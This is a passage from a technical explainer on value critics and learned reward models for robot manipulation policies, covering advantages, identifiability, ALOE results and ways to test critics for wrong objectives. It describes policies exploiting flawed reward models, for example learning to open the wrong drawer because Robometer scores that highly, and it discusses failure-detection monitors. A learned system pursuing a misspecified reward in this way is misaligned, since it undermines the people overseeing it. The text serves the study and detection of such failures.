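For example, let $\gamma = 1$ and give every state with an orange shirt a potential of 500, and every other state a potential of 0. The robot can't change the shirt's colour, so the extra reward is zero until the last step and −500 at the end, whatever the robot does. This lowers the critic's values for orange shirts by 500. The best way to fold an orange shirt hasn't changed, but someone reading the values might conclude that the robot will avoid orange shirts or handle them badly. If $\Phi$ is instead set equal to the original value function, the new value function is zero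 everywhere, even though the best policy is still the same.

The advantage doesn't have this problem:

$$\begin{aligned}
Q'(s,a) &= Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)\\
V'(s) &= V(s) - \Phi(s)\\
A'(s,a) &= Q'(s,a) - V'(s) = Q(s,a) - V(s) = A(s,a).
\end{aligned}$$

Advantages are therefore safer to interpret than values. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) gives a related result for Q-learning, which keeps a table of Q-values. One learner receives the shaping rewards, and the other instead starts with $\Phi(s)$ added to every Q-value. Given the same experience, their tables always differ by exactly $\Phi(s)$. If they choose actions by comparing Q-values within a state, as Wiewiora says most reinforcement-learning policies do, they also behave identically, so an observer could not tell from their behavior which one received the shaping rewards.

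The change in a value curve over time differs from the advantage. Amin and colleagues colour rises in their critic's output green and falls red. A rise of 30 steps' worth in one second would be green, but the advantage would be −20, because the robot would have taken 50 steps in that second to make 30 steps of progress.

Ghasemipour and colleagues used a progress reward that is partly shaping of this kind. It equals a shaping reward with the demonstrators' value function $V^{\mu}$ as its potential, plus $(1-\gamma)\,V^{\mu}(s')$. Setting aside rollouts that time out, only the second term affects which policy is best.

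Doubling every reward doubles every advantage without changing the best policy, so the sign and order of advantages mean more than their size. Advantages also depend on the policy's skill. For example, a hypothetical fast fold that takes 60 steps and works 85% of the time has an expected return of −201. If the policy normally scores −190 and rarely tries the fast fold, the fold's advantage is about −11. If practice raises the fold's success rate to 95%, its expected return becomes −107 and its advantage becomes about +83, even though the reward hasn't changed.

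### What the training data leave open

Even a perfect critic is compatible with more than one reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out exactly how much different kinds of information leave undetermined about the reward. The paper's term for this is partial identifiability, meaning that if two rewards produce the same data, collecting more of it can't distinguish them.

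| What someone knows exactly | Changes to the reward that would make no difference to it |
|---|---|
| The Q-values of a given policy | Moving reward between the possible results of an action, as long as the average stays the same |
| The advantages of a given policy | The same, and potential-based shaping |
| The returns of all complete rollouts that can occur | Shaping with a potential of zero at the start, and any change to transitions that can never be reached |
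| All the best actions in every situation | Any change that keeps exactly those actions best |

The first row may look harmless. Suppose a robot puts a cup down near the edge of a table, and the cup falls 10% of the time. One reward gives −100 if the cup falls and 0 if it stays. Another gives −10 for putting a cup there, whatever happens next. Both average −10, so the Q-values are identical. On a wobbly table where the cup falls half the time, the average is −50 under the first reward and still −10 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that this can be as bad as one likes. Wherever an action's results have different probabilities in the new environment, a reward that fits the old Q-values perfectly could have any average at all. (The proof relies on rewards that depend on an action's result, as the first one does here.)

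A state-value critic reveals less still. Someone with a perfect $V^{\pi}$ who also knew how the environment behaves could calculate

$$V^{\pi}(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[V^{\pi}(s')\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[r \mid s\big],$$

which is the reward averaged over the actions that the policy takes. The reward for anything it never does is absent from this equation.

Ambiguity does not always matter. Skalse and colleagues find that many kinds of data are enough to find an optimal policy as long as the environment stays the same, because the remaining candidates all lead to the same behaviour. Ambiguity becomes a problem when a robot leaves its training conditions. Skalse and colleagues also show that combining sources with different ambiguities narrows the possibilities, and they suggest using data from several environments.

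Recap's specified reward is known, because engineers wrote the rule and people supplied the labels, but they don't know which image features the critic uses to predict the result. If the collar and the orange patch always predicted the same result in the training rollouts, a critic that tracked either one would fit equally well, and another 600 rollouts with the same shirt wouldn't help. Until someone tries a different shirt, which feature the critic uses depends on which one the network learns more easily. Skalse and colleagues make the same point about learned rewards in environments with very different reachable states. Their theorems also assume unlimited data and complete knowledge of the state, which robots don't have, so the real ambiguity is probably larger.

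### What a time-to-success critic contains

With a reward of −1 per step and a penalty for failure, the critic's target depends on the speed of the attempt and the raters' standard for success. The size of the penalty sets how much the two count against each other. The people who choose it may think of it as a technical detail, but they are deciding how much risk of failure is acceptable to save time. In the example where a success scores −100 and a failure −1,000, one percentage point of success is worth about 9 steps, so a policy would score higher if it failed once more in every hundred attempts but made its successful folds 10 steps faster. If a failure scored −10,000, the same percentage point would be worth 99 steps.

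Yang and colleagues set the penalty to the average length of an attempt at the task. Without discounting, an attempt that failed immediately would score the same as a success of average length, and better than a slow success. Their discount of $\gamma = 0.99$ changes this comparison, but it also shrinks the effect of distant outcomes. If the discount applies at every control step, as it does in their formula, an outcome 500 steps away counts for about 0.7% of its full size. At 30 steps a second, 500 steps take about 17 seconds, while their phone-assembly task takes about 80. Early in the task, the critic would therefore give almost no information about whether the attempt will succeed.

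The target has no separate term for care, damage or side effects. Suppose one robot sets a cup down gently and another bangs it on the table, and both finish in 100 steps and pass. Both attempts get −100. A critic might still give the rough attempt a lower value if roughness often led to failures later, but only because roughness predicts failure.

Care can enter through the labels. Yang and colleagues' criteria for failure include much more than an unfinished task:

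- In phone packing, the robot fails if it drops the phone or damages something during insertion.
- In laundry folding, it fails if it hits the table, shakes the garment repeatedly, or starts to fold before the garment is flat.
- In product sorting, it fails if it squeezes other objects while grasping, hits the bin, or lets go of an object in mid-air.

The list of failures for phone assembly includes empty grasps, drops, misplaced parts and running out of time, but not collisions. Going by that list, bumping the table only delays the assembly robot, while it counts as a failure for the laundry robot. All failures within a task also carry the same penalty, so a low value doesn't show whether the critic predicts a damaged phone or one left slightly out of place.

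Engineers could keep these things apart by training another critic. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a "safety critic", which predicts, for example, the expected number of collisions. People use it to train policies under constraints. One critic might then output −109 steps and the other 0.3 collisions, but someone would first have to define and label the collisions. Recap and ALOE each estimate only one combined return.

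### Scoring actions that nobody tried

Recap's critic takes no action as input, so it can't compare two possible grasps from the same image and can only score what the camera shows after the robot has tried one. Yang and colleagues' ALOE (action-level off-policy evaluation) uses a critic $Q(s,a)$ that also takes a proposed chunk of 50 actions. It outputs a number for any chunk, including one that no robot or person has ever carried out.

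ALOE also tries to evaluate the current policy instead of the mixture in the data. Its target for a recorded chunk is

$$y_t = \sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k} + \gamma^h\, \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi}\big[Q(s_{t+h}, a')\big],$$

where $h$ is the length of the chunk and $a'$ is the next chunk, sampled from the current policy $\pi$. (The last term drops out if the rollout has ended.) The rewards come from the recording, but the estimate of what follows uses the current policy's own next move, even if an operator took over at that point. In the example of the stuck phone, the operator's rescue would no longer count as the robot's own.

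If the critic overestimates the value of an unfamiliar chunk that the policy might choose, the error becomes part of the next target and can compound. Yang and colleagues therefore train at least two estimates, each with its own small output network, and use the lowest when they update the policy. The estimates share most of their network and all of their data, so they could still all be wrong at once.

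ALOE trains the policy to imitate recorded chunks, giving more weight to those with a higher advantage, as AWR does. The policy therefore never learns directly from an untried action. Scores for other chunks affect the policy only indirectly, through the average against which each recorded chunk is compared and through the target above.

Yang and colleagues tested each final policy in 60 attempts per task. All methods started from π0.5. Their AWR baseline is the most useful comparison because it updates the policy in the same way as ALOE but uses a state-value critic fitted to observed returns.

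| Task | SFT (%) | DAgger (%) | AWR, state-value critic (%) | ALOE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone packing | 5 | 43 | 65 | 80 |
| Laundry folding | 15 | 43 | 52 | 59 |
| Product sorting | 5 | 82 | 80 | 87 |
| Phone assembly | 10 | 55 | 80 | 95 |
| Product sorting, unseen objects | – | 63 | 39 | 69 |

Across the first four rows, ALOE averages about 11 points higher than AWR, roughly three times the sampling error. On unseen objects, AWR did much worse than DAgger, which has no critic, so a critic that describes the wrong policy may be worse than none when conditions change. ALOE's lead over DAgger on unseen objects is small enough to be due to chance.

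Yang and colleagues also ran their own version of Recap on phone assembly, which reached 70%. This is weak evidence about Recap as Physical Intelligence uses it, because they built their version on π0.5, which had not gone through Recap's pre-training with advantage labels. Their version also scored below AWR, the reverse of what Amin and colleagues found.

Unlike a state-value critic, ALOE's critic takes actions as input and is trained on a target other than observed returns. An ablation on laundry folding tried to separate the effects of these two differences. The full method succeeded 58.7% of the time. Removing actions from the critic's input reduced this to 50.3%, and then replacing the target with observed returns as well reduced it to 45.0%. Each figure has a standard error of about 6 points, so the order is plausible but the size of each contribution is uncertain.

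On new rollouts by the current policy, the linear correlation between estimated and actual returns was 0.96 for the ALOE critic and 0.76 for the state-value critic. The rank correlations were much closer, at 0.93 and 0.91. The state-value critic put situations in nearly the right order but misjudged how much they differed in value, which matters because advantages are differences between estimates.

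The evidence about untried actions is thinner. Yang and colleagues had a robot shake at random on purpose, which it had not done in training, and the critic scored these movements lower than actions that led to a precise insertion. Taking the lowest estimate also seemed to help with unseen objects: success was 45% with the average of two estimates, 70% with the lower of two and 75% with the lowest of four. (A single estimate gave 60%, and it is odd that averaging two should be worse than using one.)

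Random shaking is an easy test, though, because a critic that gave low scores to everything unfamiliar would also pass it. Such a critic would also give a low score to a new and better way of inserting the phone. Testing an unfamiliar action that works would help show whether the critic's scores depend on success or only on familiarity, but Yang and colleagues don't report such a test.

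## How can a critic or reward model be tested for a wrong objective?

A critic can predict returns well on its training task while relying on the wrong feature, such as the size of an orange patch instead of the position of a collar. To look for this kind of error, engineers can check the critic's output at known mistakes, change the scene and see how the score changes, look inside the network, compare one reward with another, or train a policy on the score and observe the policy's behavior.

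All of these tests can be run on the same example, in which a robot folds the orange T-shirt into a neat rectangle but leaves the collar facing down. Under the strict criteria Amin and colleagues used for this task, the fold is a failure, so a critic that had learned the intended objective would give the finished fold a low value.

### Looking for drops at mistakes

The simplest test is to run the critic on every frame of a recorded rollout, plot the values and compare the drops with the video. Amin and colleagues show two such plots in the 2026 version of their paper. In one, the robot swings its left arm up and crumples a shirt it has already folded, then recovers and finishes. In the other, the robot opens a refrigerator but tips over the water filter it is supposed to take out. The plots mark both mistakes as having negative advantage. The 2025 version has plots for five more tasks.

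These selected examples show that the critic can react to a mistake, but not how often it misses one or how often its value estimate drops for no reason. Even if the critic had caught all of seven randomly chosen mistakes, its true miss rate could still be as high as 35% (the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval). The 2025 version also takes its failed example from the pre-training data, so the critic may have learned from the outcome of that attempt.

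Suppose the critic's value is −0.20 when the robot turns the shirt over and leaves the collar underneath. If the critic tracks the collar, the value should then fall. If it tracks the orange patch, the value will keep rising towards 0 as the shirt gets smaller. But a missing drop doesn't prove that the objective is wrong, because the critic may be predicting that the policy will turn the shirt back over. The last frames, after the robot has let go, are a better test.

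A low score doesn't always mean the robot has made a mistake. *CounterAlign* (2026), a paper on training VLA policies, plots a learned advantage along representative rollouts. The advantage tends to fall when the robot is failing, but it is also fairly low at the beginning and end of the rollouts. The paper suggests this is because the robot's early movements are ambiguous and lifting the hand at the end has little to do with the instruction.

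A stricter test is to label the robot's mistakes before anyone sees the curve. In *Graph-Reweighted Behavior Cloning with Human Interventions for Precise Robotic Manipulation* (2026), an annotator watches the raw video and marks the periods when the robot makes things worse. The researchers then compute the progress scores and check whether the scores fall during those periods, using one threshold for all methods and tasks. This gives a miss rate. Running the same check on periods without mistakes would give a false-alarm rate.

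*RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) goes further by staging the mistakes. The benchmark has 2,792 test recordings of 35 two-armed tasks, in simulation and on real robots. Some recordings start with the same kind of mistake, which the robot then ignores, corrects, or tries and fails to correct. The value should recover only if the correction works. Models that track forward progress well can still respond poorly when a task goes backwards, and they have trouble recognising an effective recovery. Some example value curves rise while a video plays in reverse, or rebound after a failed correction. With a critic like that, a robot could get a positive advantage for picking up the collar-down shirt, shaking it and putting it back collar-down.

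### Comparing successes with failures

Engineers can also check whether a critic gives successes higher scores than failures. *Imagine-RL* (2026) compares two critics on ten successful and ten failed rollouts of each of four tasks, none of them used in training. Because the critics' scales may differ, it standardises each critic's outputs before subtracting the average for failures from the average for successes. A large gap between the averages is encouraging, but the critic may still score one kind of failure as high as a success.

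Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, found a case of this with Robometer, the reward model from Liang and colleagues. A simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, but sometimes opened the upper drawer instead. They measured accuracy with AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. The overall figure is a weighted average:

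$$A_{\text{all}} = \lambda A_{\text{wrong}} + (1-\lambda) A_{\text{other}},$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of failures in which the robot opened the wrong drawer, and the two terms on the right compare successes with each kind of failure.

Robometer's AUROC was 0.85 overall, but only 0.54 for distinguishing successes from wrong-drawer failures. These were about 17% of all failures, so the equation gives an AUROC of about 0.91 for the rest, which were easy to recognise and in most of which the robot made little progress. In another set of rollouts, from a different starting policy and the policies trained from it, the overall AUROC was 0.81, but the wrong-drawer AUROC was 0.37, meaning that Robometer tended to score opening the wrong drawer higher than opening the right one.

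A high overall AUROC could easily hide the same kind of problem in the shirt example. Suppose 5% of failures were neat collar-down folds and the rest were crumpled heaps. A critic that ranked every successful fold above every heap, but couldn't tell collar-up from collar-down, could still have an overall AUROC of $0.05 \times 0.5 + 0.95 \times 1 = 0.975$. Calculating AUROC separately for collar-down folds would expose the problem, but only if someone had thought to treat them as a separate kind of failure.

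### Changing one thing at a time

A more direct test is to change a single feature and see whether the score moves. Some changes should matter and others shouldn't, so a good test includes both. For the shirt, an engineer could photograph finished folds with the collar up and down, in orange and in blue. Two imaginary critics might give these values:

| Finished fold | Critic that tracks the collar | Critic that tracks the orange patch |
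|---|---|---|
| Orange, collar up | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Orange, collar down | −0.90 | −0.01 |
| Blue, collar up | −0.01 | −0.60 |
| Blue, collar down | −0.90 | −0.60 |

The first row alone can't distinguish the critics. Finished folds are best for this test because little depends on what the robot does next. A half-folded blue shirt might correctly get a lower value than a half-folded orange one because the policy has never practised on blue shirts.

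Engineers can also keep the video the same and change the instruction. *RoboValue* includes tests in which the requested goal changes and the score should change with it. Models trained to grade partial results and individual steps handled these changes well. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) instead rewords the instruction without changing its meaning, and finds that vision-language reward models can then give contradictory scores to the same attempt.

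Either kind of rewording might fail for the collar. In Recap, the collar requirement comes from the human labels. If the training instruction was just "fold the T-shirt", training did not require the critic to learn what "collar up" means, even if it learned to recognise a bad fold.

In a simulator, engineers can edit the scene after recording an attempt. Luo and colleagues took each recorded attempt, put every object that the instruction didn't name back in its initial position, rendered the frames again and rescored them. If an attempt loses its high score when the edit closes the upper drawer, the score depended on that drawer. This technique needs no labels, but it wouldn't detect the collar problem, because the collar is part of the shirt that the robot is supposed to move.

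A digitally recoloured shirt may have odd edges, and the score may respond to those instead of the colour. Refolding a real shirt avoids this but also changes the wrinkles, so the engineer needs many pairs to average out such differences. As with separate accuracy figures, this method can only test the features people think to vary.

### Looking inside the network

Attribution methods try to find the relevant features without a list of guesses. They estimate how much each part of an image contributes to the network's output. A simple version multiplies each input $x_i$ by the slope of the value with respect to it:

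$$c_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial V}{\partial x_i}.$$

In a linear network, setting input $i$ to zero would lower the value by exactly $c_i$. Summing $c_i$ over the collar's pixels estimates the collar's contribution.

In the best-known study of a critic, *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined a network trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and other hazards. The same network produced both the value and the actions. They traced rises and falls in the value to objects on the screen, then edited the network's weights so that it could no longer detect particular hazards. The edited network failed more often because of those hazards, while its other failures changed much less. The edits gave much stronger evidence than tracing the value alone, because they showed that the network's behaviour depended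 on the features the researchers had identified.

Michaud, Gleave and Russell had less success with reward models in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020). They used saliency maps, which highlight the influential parts of an input, and found that learned rewards often relied on incidental features of the environment. But the maps also often highlighted the causes of irrelevant changes in the reward, which suggested that interpreting rewards might require quite different methods from interpreting policies.

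Recent robotics work of this kind has mostly examined policies. *VLA-Trace* (2026) measures how much of a VLA policy's attention falls on the target object while it chooses actions, and also runs knockout experiments, which disable parts of the network. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (Rogers, Lin and Brown, 2026) reports that other researchers have found features inside VLA policies that change the robot's movements when manipulated. Similar studies of the critics used to train these policies are hard to find.

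A heat map over the shirt's collar would show where the critic's information comes from, but not which feature it uses, because the same pixels contain the collar, a seam and the edge of the orange patch. An engineer could then average the critic's internal activations for collar-up folds, subtract the average for collar-down folds, and scale the result to a direction $u$ of length 1. Replacing each activation vector $h$ with $h - (h \cdot u)\,u$ removes the information along that direction. If the two kinds of fold now get the same value, the critic was probably using that information. If the values barely change, the critic may be using other information or storing the same information elsewhere too.

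In CoinRun, an edit could affect both the value and the actions because the same network produced them. Recap's critic is separate from the policy, so this experiment would show only what the critic relies on.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

If engineers have two reward functions, they can compare them without training a policy on either. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) introduced a method for this, called EPIC, in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. Potential-based shaping would distort a direct comparison, so EPIC first converts each reward into a standard form:

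$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big].$$

Here $S$ and $S'$ are random states and $A$ is a random action, all drawn independently. The added terms exactly cancel any shaping. EPIC then takes a sample of transitions, calculates the correlation $\rho$ between the two converted rewards, and defines the distance as

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

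The distance is 0 if the rewards differ only by shaping and a positive scale factor, and 1 if they are exact opposites.

The EPIC distance depends on the sample, so it can't reveal an error that appears only in cases the sample leaves out. Suppose the intended reward is 1 for a neat collar-up fold and 0 otherwise, while the learned reward is 1 for any neat fold and 0 otherwise. If the sample contains no collar-down folds, the two rewards match on every example and the distance is 0. If the sample is split equally among unfolded shirts, neat collar-up folds and neat collar-down folds, the correlation is 0.5 and the distance is also 0.5 (ignoring the correction for shaping).

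EPIC is also hard to apply to robots for other reasons. Its random states can combine into impossible transitions, such as a flat shirt that is folded and stacked one frame later, and a learned reward model may give these meaningless scores. EPIC also needs a correct reward to compare against, but engineers who could write one down for every image of a shirt would have little need for a learned one. And because EPIC compares rewards, they would first have to convert the values from a critic like Recap's into a reward, which those values don't fully determine.

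### Training a policy on the learned reward

Even a small average error in a reward can matter a lot if training leads the policy to situations where the error is large. The most realistic test is therefore to train a policy on the learned reward and judge the result independently, as McKinney, Duan and colleagues (2023) argued in *On the Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. Researchers usually test a reward model through the policy trained alongside it. That policy's behaviour helps determine which examples the reward model learns from, so the model may be accurate only for behaviour the policy produced during training. McKinney and colleagues trained new policies from scratch on the finished rewards, in small artificial problems and simulated control tasks. The new policies could fail even when the original had done well, and how badly they failed depended on the reward model's design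 and the mix of data.

Training a robot from scratch on a task like folding shirts would take far too much practice. Luo and colleagues instead started with a policy that had already learned its task by imitation. It was a single-task diffusion policy, not a VLA policy, and was small enough to train repeatedly. They fine-tuned it with PPO, using Robometer's estimate of success as the reward. As a control, they trained copies of the same policy on the simulator's own measure of task completion.

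| Reward used for training | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-drawer failures (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's measure of completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The policy started with 17.2% success and 14.1% wrong-drawer failures. An engineer who looked only at the success rate would have concluded that training on Robometer was working. The control used the same policy, task and training method, which shows that the extra wrong-drawer failures came from the reward.

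They also found a way to predict the problem before training. If training keeps the policy close to its starting point with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy changes the probability of each rollout $\tau$ according to its reward:

$$\pi^*(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{R(\tau)/\beta}.$$

When the penalty is strong, a type of outcome becomes more common if its average reward is higher than the average for the rollouts it competes with, even if it doesn't score higher than success.

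Suppose the robot initially produces 30% collar-up folds, 30% collar-down folds and 40% unfinished ones, and a reward model scores them 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1. Collar-down folds score above the average of 0.49, so they should become more common even though they score lower than collar-up ones. With $\beta = 0.5$, the formula gives 47% collar-up, 38% collar-down and 15% unfinished. Most of the improvement comes from replacing unfinished folds, but some of the replacements are collar-down folds, which are wrong. With a much weaker penalty, $\beta = 0.05$, collar-down folds would fall to about 12%, because the gap between 0.8 and 0.7 would have a much larger effect.

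Luo and colleagues tested their rule on a task in which the robot had to stack a red cube but could pick up a decoy. The initial policy chose a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy competed directly with stacking the right cube. Before training, the researchers predicted the outcome for three arrangements. Decoy stacks rose from 20% to 69% in the arrangement they expected to go wrong, and training removed them in the other two. Training on the rescored attempts described above, with the other objects put back, largely prevented the increase. Their predictions from the rule were correct in all nine studies where they applied it.

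The check takes little work because it needs only rollouts from the initial policy. But it can't predict a behaviour that doesn't occur in those rollouts, and someone has to sort the rollouts by type of outcome. The formula also describes a particular kind of training. It is at best a rough guide for Recap, which reduces each advantage to a yes-or-no label.

### Critics and policy features as failure detectors

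A critic that predicts failure could also serve as an alarm. An engineer could run Recap's critic alongside the policy and stop the robot when the predicted value falls too far. Such an alarm has to balance missed failures against false alarms. When Liang and colleagues used reward models this way, VLAC caught many failures but also flagged many successful attempts, while GPT-5 mini raised few false alarms but missed many failures. Robometer balanced the two better in a test that its own developers ran.

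Warnings can also come from the policy's own network. In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to predict failure from the last layer of a VLA policy, using successful and failed rollouts that each had a single label. They set the alarm threshold using successful rollouts so that, in theory, no more than a chosen share of future successful rollouts would trigger it. This guarantee assumes that new rollouts resemble the ones used to set the threshold, and rollouts on a new task may not.

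Averaged over four combinations of policy and simulator, the two versions of the failure detector had AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.82 on tasks used in training, and 0.78 and 0.77 on new tasks. The best alternative reached 0.74 on new tasks. The probabilities of the policy's own action tokens detected failure poorly, with AUROCs from 0.54 to 0.62, so a policy can apparently be confident while it fails. In example rollouts on a real robot, the detector raised an alarm after the policy had frozen or an object had slipped from the gripper.

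A warning is most useful while the robot can still recover. Rogers and colleagues measured this for OpenVLA on ten simulated tasks. They restored saved states from a failed attempt, let the policy continue several times from each one, and estimated its chance of recovering. The point of no return is the moment after which that chance stays at or below 10%. Before this point, their detector had an AUROC of 0.71. Its usefulness depended heavily on the threshold:

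| Predicted chance of failure that triggers the alarm | Successful attempts with a false alarm | Failures flagged before the point of no return | Median warning before that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 64% | 88% | 190 steps |
| 70% | 25% | 55% | 160 steps |
| 90% | 14% | 33% | 70 steps |

One study used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activity into many features, only a few of them active at a time. One feature was strongly active in 30 rollouts, 29 of which failed, typically with the arm almost stationary next to an object. An engineer could learn more from this feature than from a single failure score.

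Activity that predicts failure doesn't show that the policy has success as a goal. The activity came from the network's earliest layer, averaged over the image, so it may largely reflect what the cameras show, such as a cup on the floor. Recognising the task would also help a detector predict failure, because OpenVLA succeeded in 80% of attempts to put away a book but only 12% of attempts to put two pots on a stove.

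These detectors could also miss the collar-down fold. A detector like SAFE can learn to flag it only if people labelled such folds as failures. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) doesn't use failure data. It flags internal activity unlike that in the fine-tuning data and inconsistencies between overlapping action chunks, so it might miss a smooth, familiar fold that ends with the collar underneath.

### Wrong objective or lack of skill?

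Predicting that a robot will fail doesn't explain why it fails. The robot may be unable to fold the shirt collar-up, or training may have rewarded it for folding collar-down. Comparing the critic's score for the finished result with a separate human judgement can help narrow down the cause. The table below is an original analysis, not an established test.

| | Critic or reward model gives a high score | Critic or reward model gives a low score |
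|---|---|---|
| Person judges the result good | No sign of a problem | The critic underrates a good result, perhaps because it is unfamiliar |
| Person judges the result bad | Suspect the specified reward, its labels or the critic | Suspect a lack of skill or exploration, or a policy that doesn't follow the critic |

Liang and colleagues' published training method counts an attempt as successful when Robometer's estimate exceeds 60%. In the drawer experiment, Luo and colleagues found that 89% of wrong-drawer failures exceeded this threshold, compared with 73% of real successes. Most wrong-drawer failures therefore belong in the bottom-left cell. Most other failures scored low and belong in the bottom-right cell, where the robot probably just lacked the skill to open a drawer.

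If the critic gives a collar-down fold a high score, the engineer should check how raters labeled such folds in the training data. If the raters accepted them, the critic may have learned the labels correctly, and the success criteria need to change. If the raters rejected them, the critic has failed to learn the distinction, and more examples of collar-down folds might fix it.

When a collar-down fold gets a low score, the engineer can test the policy's skill by returning the shirt to the same starting position and running the policy repeatedly, much as Rogers and colleagues did with saved simulator states. If 2 of 20 attempts succeed, the estimated success rate is 10%, although the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 32%. If a person controlling the same robot usually succeeds from that position, the task is possible and the policy is weak at it.

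The practice data can show whether exploration was the problem. If the data contain no collar-up folds from that starting position, training had no good example to reinforce. If they contain many, the critic scored them correctly, and the policy can fold collar-up from another starting position, then the policy may not have learned what the critic scores highly.

This procedure has several weaknesses:

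- It works best for finished results. Halfway through a fold, a low value can mean that the critic expects the policy to fail, even if nothing is wrong yet.
- Someone has to decide what counts as a high score. That threshold should come from separate rollouts, or it will be tempting to choose one that gives the expected answer.
- The human judgement has to be better than the training labels. If the original raters couldn't see the collar on camera, a second rater with the same video will repeat their mistake, and the fold will end up in the top-left cell.
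- A high score for a bad result doesn't prove that the score caused it. The policy may have copied collar-down folds from expert corrections, which Recap labels positive without consulting the critic. Luo and colleagues could blame the reward only because they had control runs with a different one.
- Several causes can be present at once. A policy can be clumsy and also have learned from a bad critic.

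The most serious weakness is that the bottom-right cell doesn't separate a policy that consistently pursues some outcome of its own from one that is merely clumsy. The critic correctly gives both the same low score, so only their behaviour in other situations can distinguish them.

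## Does the policy pursue what the critic values?

Even an accurate critic may not show what a robot's goals are, because the policy is a separate network and may have learned to pursue something other than what the critic values. How well the two match depends partly on how the critic is used. In Recap, the critic labels the training data and is not used when the robot is running. Other methods use a critic to choose between actions while the robot is moving.

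### The case that it does

Recap's labels come largely from the critic, so training favours the actions that the critic rates highly. The policy also retains some of the critic's judgement in its own weights. Recap trains one network to act both with and without the label. Taking logarithms in the version of Bayes' rule given earlier, with $I$ for a positive label, gives

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid I, o, \ell)}{\pi_\theta(a \mid o, \ell)} = \log p(I \mid o, a, \ell) - \log p(I \mid o, \ell).$$

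The right-hand side measures how much more likely a positive label becomes once the action is known. The left-hand side is a log-ratio computed from the policy alone, so it is the policy's learned estimate of improvement.

In the made-up grasping data, the robot uses the seam 20% of the time without the positive label and 40% of the time with it, a ratio of 2 and a log-ratio of +0.69. It uses the cuff 80% of the time without the label and 60% with it, a ratio of 0.75 and a log-ratio of −0.29. Multiplying each ratio by 40%, the share of all labels that were positive, gives the policy's implied chance of a positive label, which is 80% for the seam and 30% for the cuff. These are exactly the rates in the original data, although the policy never had to predict a label.

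The estimate contains less information than the critic's output. It reflects the size of an advantage only through how often the label was positive, and it compares actions only within one situation. A good critic would give very different values to a nearly folded shirt and a shirt that has fallen on the floor, but the two could have the same log-ratios because the policy has learned a preference between actions without the forecast that produced it.

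### Reading the estimate out of the policy

The log-ratio is easy to calculate when actions are tokens. An engineer runs the network twice on a recorded chunk, once with the label and once without, and adds up the differences over the tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$:

$$\Delta = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\log \pi_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i}, I, o, \ell) - \log \pi_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i}, o, \ell)\big].$$

The label's small effects on individual tokens compound over a chunk. If a chunk has 30 tokens and the label multiplies the probability of each by 1.02, the whole chunk becomes about 1.8 times as likely.

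During training, π\*0.6 learns to produce each chunk both as FAST tokens and as continuous motion. Amin and colleagues made the two outputs independent, so the part of the network that generates the motion never receives the tokens. The token estimate therefore describes the same policy, but it may not describe the continuous motion that the arms carry out.

For the continuous motion there is only an approximation. Amin and colleagues derive a lower bound on the log-probability of a chunk from the flow-matching error. Subtracting the bound without the label from the bound with it gives

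$$\hat\Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\eta,\omega}\Big[w(\eta)\big(\lVert e_{\varnothing}\rVert^2 - \lVert e_{I}\rVert^2\big)\Big],$$

where $\omega$ is the noise, $\eta$ sets how much of it goes into the blend, $w$ is a weight, and $e_I$ and $e_\varnothing$ are the network's errors with and without the label. If the label helps the network to reconstruct the recorded motion, the estimate is positive.

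However, the difference between two lower bounds isn't a bound on the difference between the true values. Suppose the bounds are −10 with the label and −12 without it, which gives an estimate of +2. If the true log-probabilities are −9 and −8, the true log-ratio is −1 and the estimate has the wrong sign. The log-probabilities can be calculated exactly, but with 700 numbers in a chunk (50 commands for two six-jointed arms with grippers), this is too slow for training. It might be fast enough for a few hundred chunks that an engineer wants to check.

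The slope of the estimate is much easier to get than its height. In an ideally trained flow-matching network, for a partly formed chunk $x$ at stage $\tau$,

$$\nabla_x \log p(I \mid x, o, \ell) = \frac{\tau}{1-\tau}\big[v_\theta(x,\tau,I,o,\ell) - v_\theta(x,\tau,o,\ell)\big].$$

The difference in brackets is the one Recap multiplies by $\beta$ when the robot runs. Each step from noise to motion therefore moves the chunk toward familiar actions and in the direction that increases the policy's own estimate of improvement. This is the strongest sense in which a Recap policy pursues something it learned from the critic.

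An engineer could also use these formulas to test the policy in unfamiliar cases, such as the blue shirt and the shirt that starts face down. The engineer would calculate the policy's estimate and the critic's advantage for the same recorded chunks, then check whether the two rank the chunks in a similar order. Amin and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

### A student replication

In a 2026 course report, Stanford University students tested whether the label affects behaviour. They applied Recap's recipe to Ψ0, an open VLA policy for humanoid robots, on a simulated task in which the robot bends down and picks up an object. They collected 500 rollouts and trained a small critic on them. They then labelled the 30% of moments with the highest advantage "high" and the rest "low", and trained the policy on the labelled data.

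The critic was fairly weak. From the first frame of an attempt, it separated future successes from future failures with an AUROC of 0.703 on 50 held-out rollouts. Its ranking of attempts by return was worse, with a Kendall's τ of 0.294. The students then ran each policy 500 times:

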